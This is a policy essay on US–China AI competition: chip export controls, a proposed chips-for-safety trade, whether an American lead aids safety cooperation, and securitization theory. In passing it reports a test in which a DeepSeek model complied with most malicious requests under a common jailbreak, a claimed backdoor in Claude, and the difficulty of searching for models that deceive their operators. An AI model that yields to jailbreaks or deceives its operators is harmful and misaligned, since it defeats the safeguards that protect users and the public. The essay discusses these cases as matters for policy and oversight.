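Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, debated this trade with Mallaby on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. McGuire thinks the American lead will grow as frontier training needs more chips, so the US would give up much more by easing the controls than Mallaby assumes. He also asked, in effect, why the US should give China anything in return for safety commitments. No government wants a model that makes biological weapons easy to build, so China has its own reasons to prevent one.

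The best objection to Mallaby's trade is that China may benefit from the safety commitment itself. If the commitment is worth +1 to China instead of −2, Beijing should make it without receiving any chips. Offering chips might even make things worse, because a government that expects a reward has a reason to hold back safety measures it would otherwise have taken and to exaggerate how burdensome they are.

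Mallaby expects Beijing to restrict the most dangerous models at home to protect the stability of the Chinese internet. But it might still let Chinese companies publish versions abroad, where the damage would fall mostly on Western countries. Self-interest wouldn't lead Beijing to stop those releases, so Washington could still gain from a trade. This usefully narrows Mallaby's proposal, since Washington would have reason to trade chips only for measures that protect others more than they protect China.

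It is less clear that Beijing would agree to such a trade. Mallaby bases his view on about 30 conversations, in which Chinese researchers and executives often raised safety without prompting. But his own translator warned him that this was an elite discussion and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except acceleration. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who debated Mallaby, doubts that the nuclear comparison holds, because everyone can recognise a nuclear weapon, while harmful and harmless uses of AI are hard to tell apart in a treaty. That would make a safety commitment hard to define precisely, and so less valuable in exchange for chips.

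### Would Beijing accept payment in chips?

According to Brookings, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing objected, and by mid-May 2026 Nvidia hadn't sold them any. A government that discourages its companies from buying a chip already on sale may not give up much for permission to buy more. In the worked example, China accepts the trade only if it values the chips at more than 2.

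Chinese companies want computing power. McGuire estimates that even on generous assumptions Huawei would make about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and he notes that Chinese developers regularly complain of a shortage. The companies would therefore gain from the deal, but the government that has to sign it worries about depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

Beijing probably wants chipmaking equipment more than chips, since equipment would reduce its dependence instead of prolonging it. McGuire calls this equipment the foundation of the American controls. Offering it would therefore be more likely to tempt China, but it would also be the most dangerous trade for Washington, because a factory would keep producing chips after relations broke down.

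The offer to lift chip controls may also be losing value. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the assumption that chips are a lasting chokepoint, because smugglers get round the controls, developers find ways to do more with less hardware, and small models used widely across an economy can matter more than the largest one. The commentary is about slowing China down and doesn't discuss a trade for safety, but if chip controls weaken each year, a promise to lift them becomes less valuable too.

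If the offer of chips is quickly losing value, one could argue that Washington should sell now, before the offer is worthless, which is close to Mallaby's view. But one could also argue that such an offer can't sustain a commitment meant to last for decades.

Relaxing the chip controls would probably still be worth something to China, though neither government could say with much confidence how much. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and DeepSeek's efficient models don't show what it would have built with more chips.

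Chatham House prefers several layers of control, including limits on training compute, checks on who uses a model through the cloud, and restrictions on what they may ask it. That might also make bargaining easier, because Washington could relax one layer and keep the others, whereas a single ban leaves it with only one large concession to make. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, want the rules to protect America's lead in total compute instead of keeping each chip sold to China a generation behind. Negotiators could also raise or lower a total by small amounts.

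AI safety also competes with other US goals for the same chip concessions. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing's rare earth controls frightened Washington into a technological détente, and that Washington may be giving up long-term advantage for short-term calm. If he is right, Washington has already been making chip concessions in return for minerals and calm, and can't offer the same concessions again for safety commitments. Beijing would also have learned that it can get some of what it wants without promising anything about AI.

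### Delivered chips and broken promises

A chips-for-safety deal would be lopsided even if both sides liked the terms, because the government that received the chips would keep them, while the other could only hope that the safety commitments were honored.

If the United States delivered all the chips at once, China could then drop its safety commitment and save 2. China would end with +5 instead of +3, and the United States with −3. The usual remedy is to deliver in instalments. For example, the chips could be split into five equal yearly lots, each worth 1 to China and costing the United States 0.6. Each year of the safety commitment would be worth 0.8 to the United States and cost China 0.4. This assumes that the chips don't reduce the value of the commitment.

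| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All chips at the start, China keeps its promise | +1 | +3 |
| All chips at the start, China breaks it at once | −3 | +5 |
| Five lots, China keeps its promise | +1 | +3 |
| Five lots, China breaks it in year one and deliveries stop | −0.6 | +1 |

Instalments cut the American loss from 3 to 0.6 and make cheating a bad choice for China, at least early on. In the fifth year, China would do slightly better by breaking its promise, ending with +3.4, because no further lot would be at stake. If Washington expects that, it won't send the last lot, which gives China a reason to cheat in the fourth year, and so on back to the first. An agreement with no fixed end avoids this problem, but after a few years China would already own most of the chips and might care less about the next delivery.

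Delivering chips in instalments also works only if violations are caught within the year. It would be obvious if a developer published a model's weights, but a secret training run or a careless safety test could go unnoticed until long after several more shipments had arrived.

McGuire described a concession that Washington could take back, which is letting Chinese companies rent computing power from American clouds. If the United States stopped exporting chips, he said, the effect would take a few years, presumably because the chips already delivered would keep working. But it could "press a button" and shut off cloud access. Mallaby objected that a cloud provider can't switch off Chinese customers if it doesn't know who they are. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule partly address this objection. But the rule also tightens the supply of cloud computing, the form of computing power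 that would be easiest to use in a bargain.

Offering Chinese companies rented computing power in exchange for safety commitments has limits. Washington could cut off access to stop the next training run, but a company would already have copied the weights from the last one to China. Beijing would also be reluctant to let its AI industry depend on computing power that Washington could shut off.

China faces a version of the same problem. It could disclose where its AI chips are, or close a model line that had won customers around the world, and Washington could then restore the controls. Washington has reversed its chip policy more than once since 2025. Given that record, Chinese officials would want the licences first, while American officials would want to see the safety measures first. The 1946 plan for atomic energy failed over a similar dispute about the order of steps.

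Congress further weakens the American promise. In Musgrave's model, a president can put together a package, but either the legislature or the foreign government can veto it. Presidents can ease chip controls through the Commerce Department without a vote in Congress, but Congress could reimpose them by law. MacCarthy and Schonander note that some members were already trying to write tough new limits into law.

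### Keeping safety off the price list

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, rejects the trade for a different reason. Making AI safe is a complicated problem that keeps changing, and he thinks people make progress on it only if they want to. A government that did safety work as a concession would do it half-heartedly. He says the Americans should walk away if looser chip controls are all that Chinese officials want from the talks.

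The argument is strong for work that depends on effort and judgement. No contract can specify a diligent search for ways a model might deceive its operators, so a laboratory rewarded for searching could meet the terms without looking very hard. The argument is weaker for things outsiders can see, such as whether a company published its weights or let inspectors into a building, because these don't depend on the company's enthusiasm. Countries have accepted nuclear inspectors partly in return for help with nuclear energy, and their mixed motives haven't made the inspections useless.

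Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep developing AI while reducing its risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would meet to exchange warnings about new dangers and methods for detecting them. Binding agreements would be a bonus. The meetings would also give each side some idea of what the other is doing, so that it doesn't assume the worst and race faster.

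Sheehan distinguishes confidence in the other side's understanding from confidence in its intentions, and he doesn't ask either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials said they took a risk very seriously, the Americans couldn't rely on it, but a few hours of detailed questions would probably reveal whether the officials had thought about the problem. His argument seems right but limited, since a government can fully understand a danger and still decide to run the risk.

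MacCarthy and Schonander apply Sheehan's approach to the agenda for safety talks. They argue that any talks on export controls should be held separately, and that the United States shouldn't even consider offering better chips in return for Chinese limits on open models. This separation would bind both sides, so Washington would also have to stop using safety talks to hold back Chinese models, which is harder for it than keeping chips off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone discussion of red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

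Singer wants both governments to acknowledge that extreme risks exist and that each country gains from controlling them, and then to compare how they test for them. He thinks this has become possible because China now does some of this work unprompted. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. On this view, the US doesn't need to offer chips in exchange for safety testing, because China already wants to do it. A sceptic could answer that the Shanghai results show only that a Chinese lab will run tests, which costs little compared with delaying a profitable model that fails them.

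Even McGuire, who wants much tighter chip controls, would keep chips out of the safety talks. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith unless Washington applies maximum pressure. So people who disagree about whether to ease or tighten the controls can still agree to leave them off the agenda, but they can't make China agree. Mallaby thinks Chinese officials reasonably see the controls as "an act of aggression", so China may raise them at any meeting.

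The more basic trouble with parallel action is that each government counts only the damage to itself. Imagine a safeguard that costs a country 5 and prevents expected damage of 8, half of it at home and half in the other country:

| | Cost | Damage avoided at home | Result for each country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One country adopts it alone | 5 | 4 | −1 for the country that pays, +4 for the other |
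| Both adopt it | 5 | 8 | +3 |

Both countries would gain if both adopted the safeguard, but neither would adopt it alone, and sharing best practices would not change that. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and says the two governments would then have to adapt quickly.

The United States and China could adapt the example without trading chips, with each accepting a safeguard because the other accepts the same one. This is still a bargain, so it goes beyond what MacCarthy and Schonander want for now, but it avoids giving a rival the technology that makes it dangerous. If one side cheats, the other can stop without having shipped anything it can't get back. The two countries would still need some way to check compliance, and the arrangement would fail if either government thought the safeguard slowed it down more than it slowed its rival.

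## Does a larger American lead help safety cooperation?

Some supporters of chip controls argue that the controls make safety cooperation more likely. Chris McGuire wants "maximum pressure" on chips alongside a dialogue confined to safety. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists using a dangerous model, so it won't accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. He expects the American lead to grow from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four if Washington closes every gap in its controls. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, even if it had to accept limits on its own. According to Domino Theory, he also told Politico that a long lead would let the US work out the rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

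Anthropic's policy memo *2028* (May 2026) argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will release models faster and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic wants the US to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to deprive of chips, so it would gain from this policy even if the safety argument were wrong.

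Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar claim in May about talks that had already begun. He credited the American lead for "wholesome discussions" with Beijing on AI, according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026).

The argument needs three things to be true:

- The controls give the United States a longer lead.
- American companies and officials spend some of that lead on safety.
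- China, because it is behind, agrees to rules.

### How much lead do the controls buy?

The United States has a lead. A Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from export controls, because nobody can observe how China would have done if it had been free to buy chips since 2022.

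The newsletter ChinaTalk has estimated how many months the November 2026 rule on rented computing power delays Chinese companies in getting compute. If the rule makes them wait until June for an amount of compute they would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. The model counts only chips installed in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including those rented abroad, because frontier training needs large clusters.

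ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, but about a third of what Chinese developers could use to train their best models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and its estimates have changed considerably. In April, it put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third.

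The title of the article gives the gain as six months. The result depends heavily on how much rented compute the rule actually stops, which accounts for about half the spread in the model's results. Each additional 10 percentage points stopped adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. Taking "a little over a month" as 1.1 and assuming a straight line from zero gives a rough idea of the range:

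| Share of rented compute the rule stops | Delay by the end of 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| 25 percent | about 3 months |
| 55 percent | about 6 months |
| 90 percent | about 10 months |

As written, the rule covers nearly all the large rented clusters that ChinaTalk can identify, but officials may approve many licences, and chips may reach Chinese users through intermediaries. The exception for systems that recommend content could also reduce what the rule covers. The company DayOne runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, and gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer that has a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this customer is ByteDance. If US officials read the exception generously, much of the capacity at those sites might be exempt.

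ChinaTalk also doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule. A week after it came out, President Trump got Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive in a scandal over diverted chips. But Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese developers, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The report also says Chinese companies are already looking for computing power in the US and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China.

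A six-month delay in compute probably means a shorter delay in what Chinese models can do. ChinaTalk expects this because followers learn from what leaders have tried, can distil their models, and may steal their weights. Anthropic stresses an effect that would widen the gap in capability, since more compute allows more experiments, which produce better training methods. Both effects are plausible, but the ChinaTalk model leaves them out.

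Even if each month of compute delay added a full month to the American lead in capability, a six-month delay would extend that lead from eight months to fourteen. That is within Anthropic's target but short of McGuire's eighteen months. McGuire would answer that he also wants to close other gaps, including smuggling, licensed chip sales and exports of chipmaking equipment.

There is fairly good evidence that a chip shortage slows Chinese developers. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July. But a joint US–UK assessment put that model only about six months behind in hacking ability, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Four years of controls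 have kept Chinese developers behind, but have not produced the long lead that the argument depends on.

### Do the controls shorten their own effect?

The controls might also push China to make the chips it can't buy. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, points out that the controls leave the whole Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia, and that domestic chipmakers can't meet demand but might begin to from 2027. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to the Journal's sources. If the training succeeds, it will be the best evidence so far that Chinese chips can train a frontier model.

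Anthropic doubts that the controls made much difference to this effort, which Beijing had begun years before 2022. Its memo cites an analysis in which Huawei's computing power output falls by half relative to Nvidia's, to 2 percent in 2027. That is good evidence that the American advantage in chips won't vanish soon, but weaker evidence against the claim that the controls sped China up, because a government can want its own chip industry for years before its companies want the chips. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China told the Journal that losing American technology could make Chinese companies take chip development more seriously, but that "it is going to take a while".

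If AI changes the balance of power by 2028, as Anthropic expects, China's chips in the 2030s will not matter. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks general-purpose technologies take decades to transform economies and armies (*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, ChinAI). On that timetable, export controls trade lasting leverage for a lead that may end before it is useful. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) accept that the controls have slowed China but think they only delay when it gets very powerful AI.

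### Do companies and governments spend the lead on safety?

In theory, a lead can allow a team to be more cautious. Ding cites a well-known model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams race to build powerful AI and safety work slows them down. In one version, there are two teams, and both know who is ahead. The leader's level of safety, s, ranges from 0 to 1 and is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. The leader is ahead by d, so the follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than d below s. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

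Here s is the leader's level of safety, d is how far below that level the follower must go to win, and e is the share of the value the follower loses if the leader wins. The follower's expected value is about s − d if it cuts safety just enough to win, and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Cutting safety is the better choice for the follower whenever s is greater than d/e, so d/e is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake it.

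| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Most safety the leader can afford (d/e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Doubling the lead doubles the leader's room for safety, which is a simple version of Anthropic's argument. But if the measures that doubled the lead also doubled the enmity between the two countries, the leader would have no more room for safety than before.

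The model also treats each country as one team. Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google, and a two-year American lead over DeepSeek would not stop either company from releasing an AI model first. For a national lead to result in more caution, the American companies would have to agree to slow down together, or their government would have to make them.

Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. But the result he quotes from Armstrong and colleagues addresses a slightly different question, how the number of teams affects safety. They found that when teams can't see each other's progress, adding more teams reduces safety at low levels of capability and improves it at high ones. Their result doesn't show how big a lead should be.

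Anthropic's evidence about safety practices doesn't settle this either. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by a US government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they compare companies in two countries at one time. To show that a narrow gap causes carelessness, Anthropic would need evidence that developers became less careful as the gap closed.

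The delays of 2026 are more informative. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners instead of releasing it to everyone. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. Anthropic seems to have used its lead for safety. Holding the model back gave defenders time to repair software, and it would have protected them much less if a rival had already published an equally capable model. But Anthropic's lead over China was well under a year. The case therefore shows that a modest lead can be useful, and it is little evidence about whether a longer one would be used better.

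The three weeks in June when Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline are a weaker example of delay, because the company didn't choose it. The Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off foreigners. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That supports part of Anthropic's case, because a developer that is far ahead loses less by delaying. It also shows a limit of denying chips to China, which doesn't affect comparable models from other American companies.

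In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a much larger delay, a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He said this would need China's cooperation, and he wanted to keep the chip controls so that the United States stayed ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America.

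Other officials also talk about protecting the lead. Bessent said in June that America's biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Defence chief Pete Hegseth told Mitchell (2026, *Hegseth*) that he wanted both guardrails and an advantage, and described a "competing tension" between them.

Supporters of the argument could reply that officials guard the lead because it is short and would relax if it reached eighteen months. That may be true, but nobody in the administration has said how long the lead must be before they would give up any of it, so any lead can seem too short. Congress could make the claim testable by requiring longer testing before release whenever independent assessors put the American lead above an agreed number of months.

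### Would China accept rules from behind?

Bessent thinks Beijing wants to discuss guardrails because it is behind. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he told CNBC that there would probably be no such talks if China were leading, and that the United States would put "US best practices, US values" on AI and "roll those out to the world". His explanation of Beijing's interest makes some sense, because a country that is behind has the most to gain from rules that restrain the leader.

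If a leading China would have no interest in guardrails, as McGuire argues, a leading America may not have much either. Trump was already reluctant to add them when the American lead was a matter of months. A longer lead could make Beijing more willing to sign an agreement but Washington less willing. McGuire recognises part of this, since he expects the United States to accept "even modest constraints" on its own AI.

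McGuire also gives a reason to doubt that China would sign. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. A government that thinks this way would be especially suspicious of a limit on training proposed by a rival that had just doubled its lead, because it would see the limit as a way to make its own disadvantage permanent.

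The nuclear record gives his argument only limited support. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis, then signed a hotline agreement and the partial test ban within nine months. But the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons both before and after the crisis, so its lead can't explain the change. The test ban also left Moscow free to keep testing underground and catch up. The first agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly as many as the United States. Moscow had rejected Washington's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, made when the United States had a monopoly on the bomb.

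McGuire expects China to keep an agreement because it would fear that superior American models could detect a violation. He doesn't explain how a better model would find a secret training run without inspectors or data from Chinese data centres. The same imbalance would leave China badly placed to check on the United States or punish it for cheating, so Beijing would be accepting a deal that only the United States could enforce.

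Triolo's objection is about what happens in the meantime. He wrote that Anthropic's memo doesn't explain how deeper safety work would survive "sharper competitive denial". Describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes, he argued, "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". The Shenzhen meeting three days after the November rule is some evidence against this claim as applied to dialogue in general. But Triolo was writing about technical exchanges, in which engineers, unlike presidents at a meeting, have to admit what their models can do and where their safeguards fail.

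Some proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement rely on mechanisms built into the chips, and Ding also thinks tighter controls would undermine cooperation on them. If the controls also push Chinese developers onto Huawei's hardware, mechanisms in American chips would reveal little about what those developers train.

In China, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks China does take AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem (Trivium China, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote on his personal blog that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He also said he felt forced to keep racing because other companies would build the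 same models anyway. Liu is only one engineer, but his blog went viral.

Brundage and Werner think Beijing might respond to a threatening American lead by cutting corners on safety, or even speeding up plans to invade Taiwan. They want the United States to keep competing while assuring China's leaders that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine their rule, which they think would make it easier for Beijing to take precautions. Washington could offer that assurance and keep its chip controls, but Beijing would be hard to convince. Amodei's essay also combined chip controls with a call for cooperation, and Global Times dismissed it as containment.

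## What changes when AI becomes a national security issue?

Amodei's request for cooperation is based on the idea that AI threatens people everywhere, which would give the United States and China a reason to restrain it together, while his request for chip controls assumes that Chinese AI threatens Americans, which would give Washington a reason to stay ahead. Political scientists study how governments come to treat an issue in the second way. They call this securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable.

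### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver treated "security" as a speech act in *On Security* (1995). A speech act is an utterance that does something, as "I promise" does. A minister who calls an issue a matter of national security claims the right to handle it by unusual means. Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which asks four things about any such claim:

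- Who declares the threat? It is usually someone with authority, such as a president or an agency.
- What do they say is in danger? Usually it is a state, but it can be a religion, a culture or nature.
- Which audience has to accept the claim? If that audience refuses, the attempt fails.
- What exceptional measures follow, such as secrecy or emergency powers?

The online essay *Against Aschenbrenner* illustrates how little the size of a danger determines a country's response. If a coal plant near a border killed ten people a year in the neighbouring country through air pollution, nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. But if a missile from across the border killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

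The first chip controls fit the theory fairly well. In October 2022 BIS said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons and speed up military decisions, and that this endangered American national security. American companies had to comply whether or not they agreed. The Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies make machines that advanced chip factories need, did not have to comply, so Washington spent months persuading them. Both introduced their own controls in 2023. Washington was less successful in persuading its audience to accept the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Nvidia and several friendly governments rejected the idea that American security required licences for chips almost everywhere, and the Trump administration dropped the rule.

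Officials can also talk about danger without naming an enemy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes threat-based language, which identifies an adversary and calls for urgent action, from risk-based language, which focuses on causes of possible harm and calls for precautions. Both differ from the language of ordinary politics, in which governments trade off one aim against another.

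### When humanity is in danger

In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver extended the theory to macrosecuritisation, which means presenting something as a threat to a whole civilisation or to humanity rather than to one state. The earlier theory predicted that such claims would have difficulty gaining acceptance, because it is hard to find an audience above the level of states. Humanity also lacks the rivals that a nation can define itself against.

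Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why states so often fail to act on threats to all of humanity. His dissertation's abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, explains this mainly by relations between the great powers, since no world authority can act for humanity. The powers face competing views of a dangerous technology, either as a threat to humanity that they must restrain together or as a means of defence against a rival that threatens the nation. Collective action fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

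Sears thought that which account wins depends on how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups have the influence and interest to push one account, and what leaders believe. He studied the failed attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, his wider list of cases includes some partial successes, such as the protection of the ozone layer.

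Biological weapons are an awkward case for the theory, because a national security argument led to a rule that protected everyone. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states dismantled their programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the convention. The United States wanted to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire such weapons.

Rivalry also may not be the main reason for the failures. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a paper building on Sears's work, points out that people disagreed from the start about whether nuclear weapons endangered humanity. People disagree about AI in the same way. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look at how officials think about time, since to accept a warning of extinction they must treat humanity's future as something that could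 end. If either explanation is right, friendlier relations between Washington and Beijing wouldn't be enough to produce joint action on AI.

### Washington drops the word "safety"

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes what followed. In February the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in December the international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. The essay interprets these changes as a move from "safety", which implies a shared vulnerability, to "security", which implies an advantage to protect.

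Britain renamed its AI safety body the AI Security Institute, but neither the new American name nor the new international one contains the word "security". The international network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Better evidence that the United States has moved AI safety toward national security came in June 2026, when Trump issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes them as placing AI safety "firmly within a national security framework". The order and memorandum also promote testing of frontier models and cooperation between companies and government, so some of the work once called safety has returned under another label.

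Biden's government had used both kinds of language at once. Its executive order of 30 October 2023 came thirteen days after its Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded passages in 25 American texts by theme and compared that order with a report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise the president and Congress:

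| Theme | Share of coded passages in Biden's order | Share in the commission's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | 20.3 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Militarization | 1.6 percent | 10.7 percent |

The commission's report also refers to China 696 times. A commission on national security will naturally discuss armies and rivals, so the contrast partly reflects the choice of texts. But it suggests that which agency writes a document matters, as well as who is president.

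The security case for chip controls rests mostly on the fact that outsiders can't see how the chips are used. The same Nvidia processor can train a customer service chatbot or a system that picks out targets in satellite images. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces, and American officials can't check what a chip is doing once it is in a Chinese data centre. On this argument, a control that covered only military buyers would be easy to evade, so Washington has to restrict Chinese companies in general. The remote access rule sorts customers by headquarters rather than use for the same reason.

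American policy hasn't followed this argument consistently. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for a cut of the proceeds. Officials argued that selling would help security by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But governments rarely sell exemptions from measures they think their survival depends on, so taking a share of the revenue looks more like ordinary politics.

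### Human control and "overstretching" in Beijing

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping devoted one of the four main parts of his speech to AI safety, calling on countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, pairs this with Xi's demand that month to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others".

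In the theory's terms, Xi accepted that AI can endanger everyone but rejected the American claim that Chinese AI endangers the United States. These positions are compatible, because a government can want every AI system under human control and still think that a ban on selling chips to a battery company is unrelated to that goal.

The distinction between safety and security is harder to maintain in Chinese, which uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Washington's change of vocabulary is therefore partly lost in translation. A joint glossary from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University gives parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, which helps specialists but doesn't bind either government.

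Chinese ministries routinely use Xi's objection. In October 2026, after Washington banned government agencies from using DeepSeek, the foreign ministry accused it of overstretching national security. A month later the commerce ministry responded to the remote access rule by saying the United States had "generalized the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

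The same suspicion extends to safety talks. Before the New York dialogue in September, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The account's posts aren't official policy, but they are a fair guide to what the state is willing to let the public hear. Xiao (2026), who helps run a security research centre at Tsinghua, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that many in China believe American security language hides an intention to contain the country. Xiao uses the word "securitization" to describe the change in how American policy treats AI.

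There are some grounds for the suspicion, since both McGuire and Bessent hope to see American rules adopted abroad. More generally, Vuori (2024), in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, argues that appeals to the survival of humanity often hide who is making them, which lends moral weight to narrower interests. A state that makes such an appeal is also bidding to be a leading power. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a similar question about Sears's own work, asking whether a security policy for all of humanity would protect people or extend the reach of the powerful.

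Beijing complains that Washington overstretches the concept of national security, but it also uses the concept broadly when it suits. It invoked national security for its proposed controls on solar technology and again for robots. When China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba banned the model internally. Thorbecke notes that China's earlier AI rules concentrated on political control of AI output. China has also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some people in Washington see as an attempt to build rival institutions.

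Xiao adds that Western governments tend to expect trust to grow out of rules and transparency, while Chinese diplomacy more often expects trust to come before cooperation. If so, an American proposal for mutual inspections might look to Beijing like the wrong first step. The difference can't be absolute, since China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and admitted foreign inspectors without trusting every other member. But it does make the timing of new restrictions more important. In September Xiao asked both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington announced the remote access rule eleven days before the reported date of the next round of AI talks.

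### Two conclusions from "this model is dangerous"

Suppose that a laboratory tells its government that a new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. Officials can believe every word of this and still reach two quite different policies:

| | The nation is in danger | Everyone is in danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might do the damage? | A rival that gets the model | Anyone who gets it, or the model itself |
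| Whom must officials persuade? | Their own legislature, companies and allies | The rival government too |
| What happens to the model? | The rival can't have it, or the chips to build one like it | Both countries test such models and guard their weights |
| What happens to the flaws it finds? | Friendly countries hear about them | Everyone who runs the software hears about them |

Anthropic handled its Mythos model mostly as a national security issue. Its programme to repair software flaws left out China, although Chinese power stations and hospitals also run flawed software. This was understandable, because anyone who learns how to find the flaws can also attack other people's systems.

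CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model complied with nearly all malicious requests under a common jailbreak can also be read in both ways. An official worried about AI from every country could conclude that all developers should have to pass the same test before release, while an official worried about China could conclude that Americans shouldn't use Chinese models. Before handing over a model for testing, a Chinese company might reasonably wonder which of these officials will get the result.

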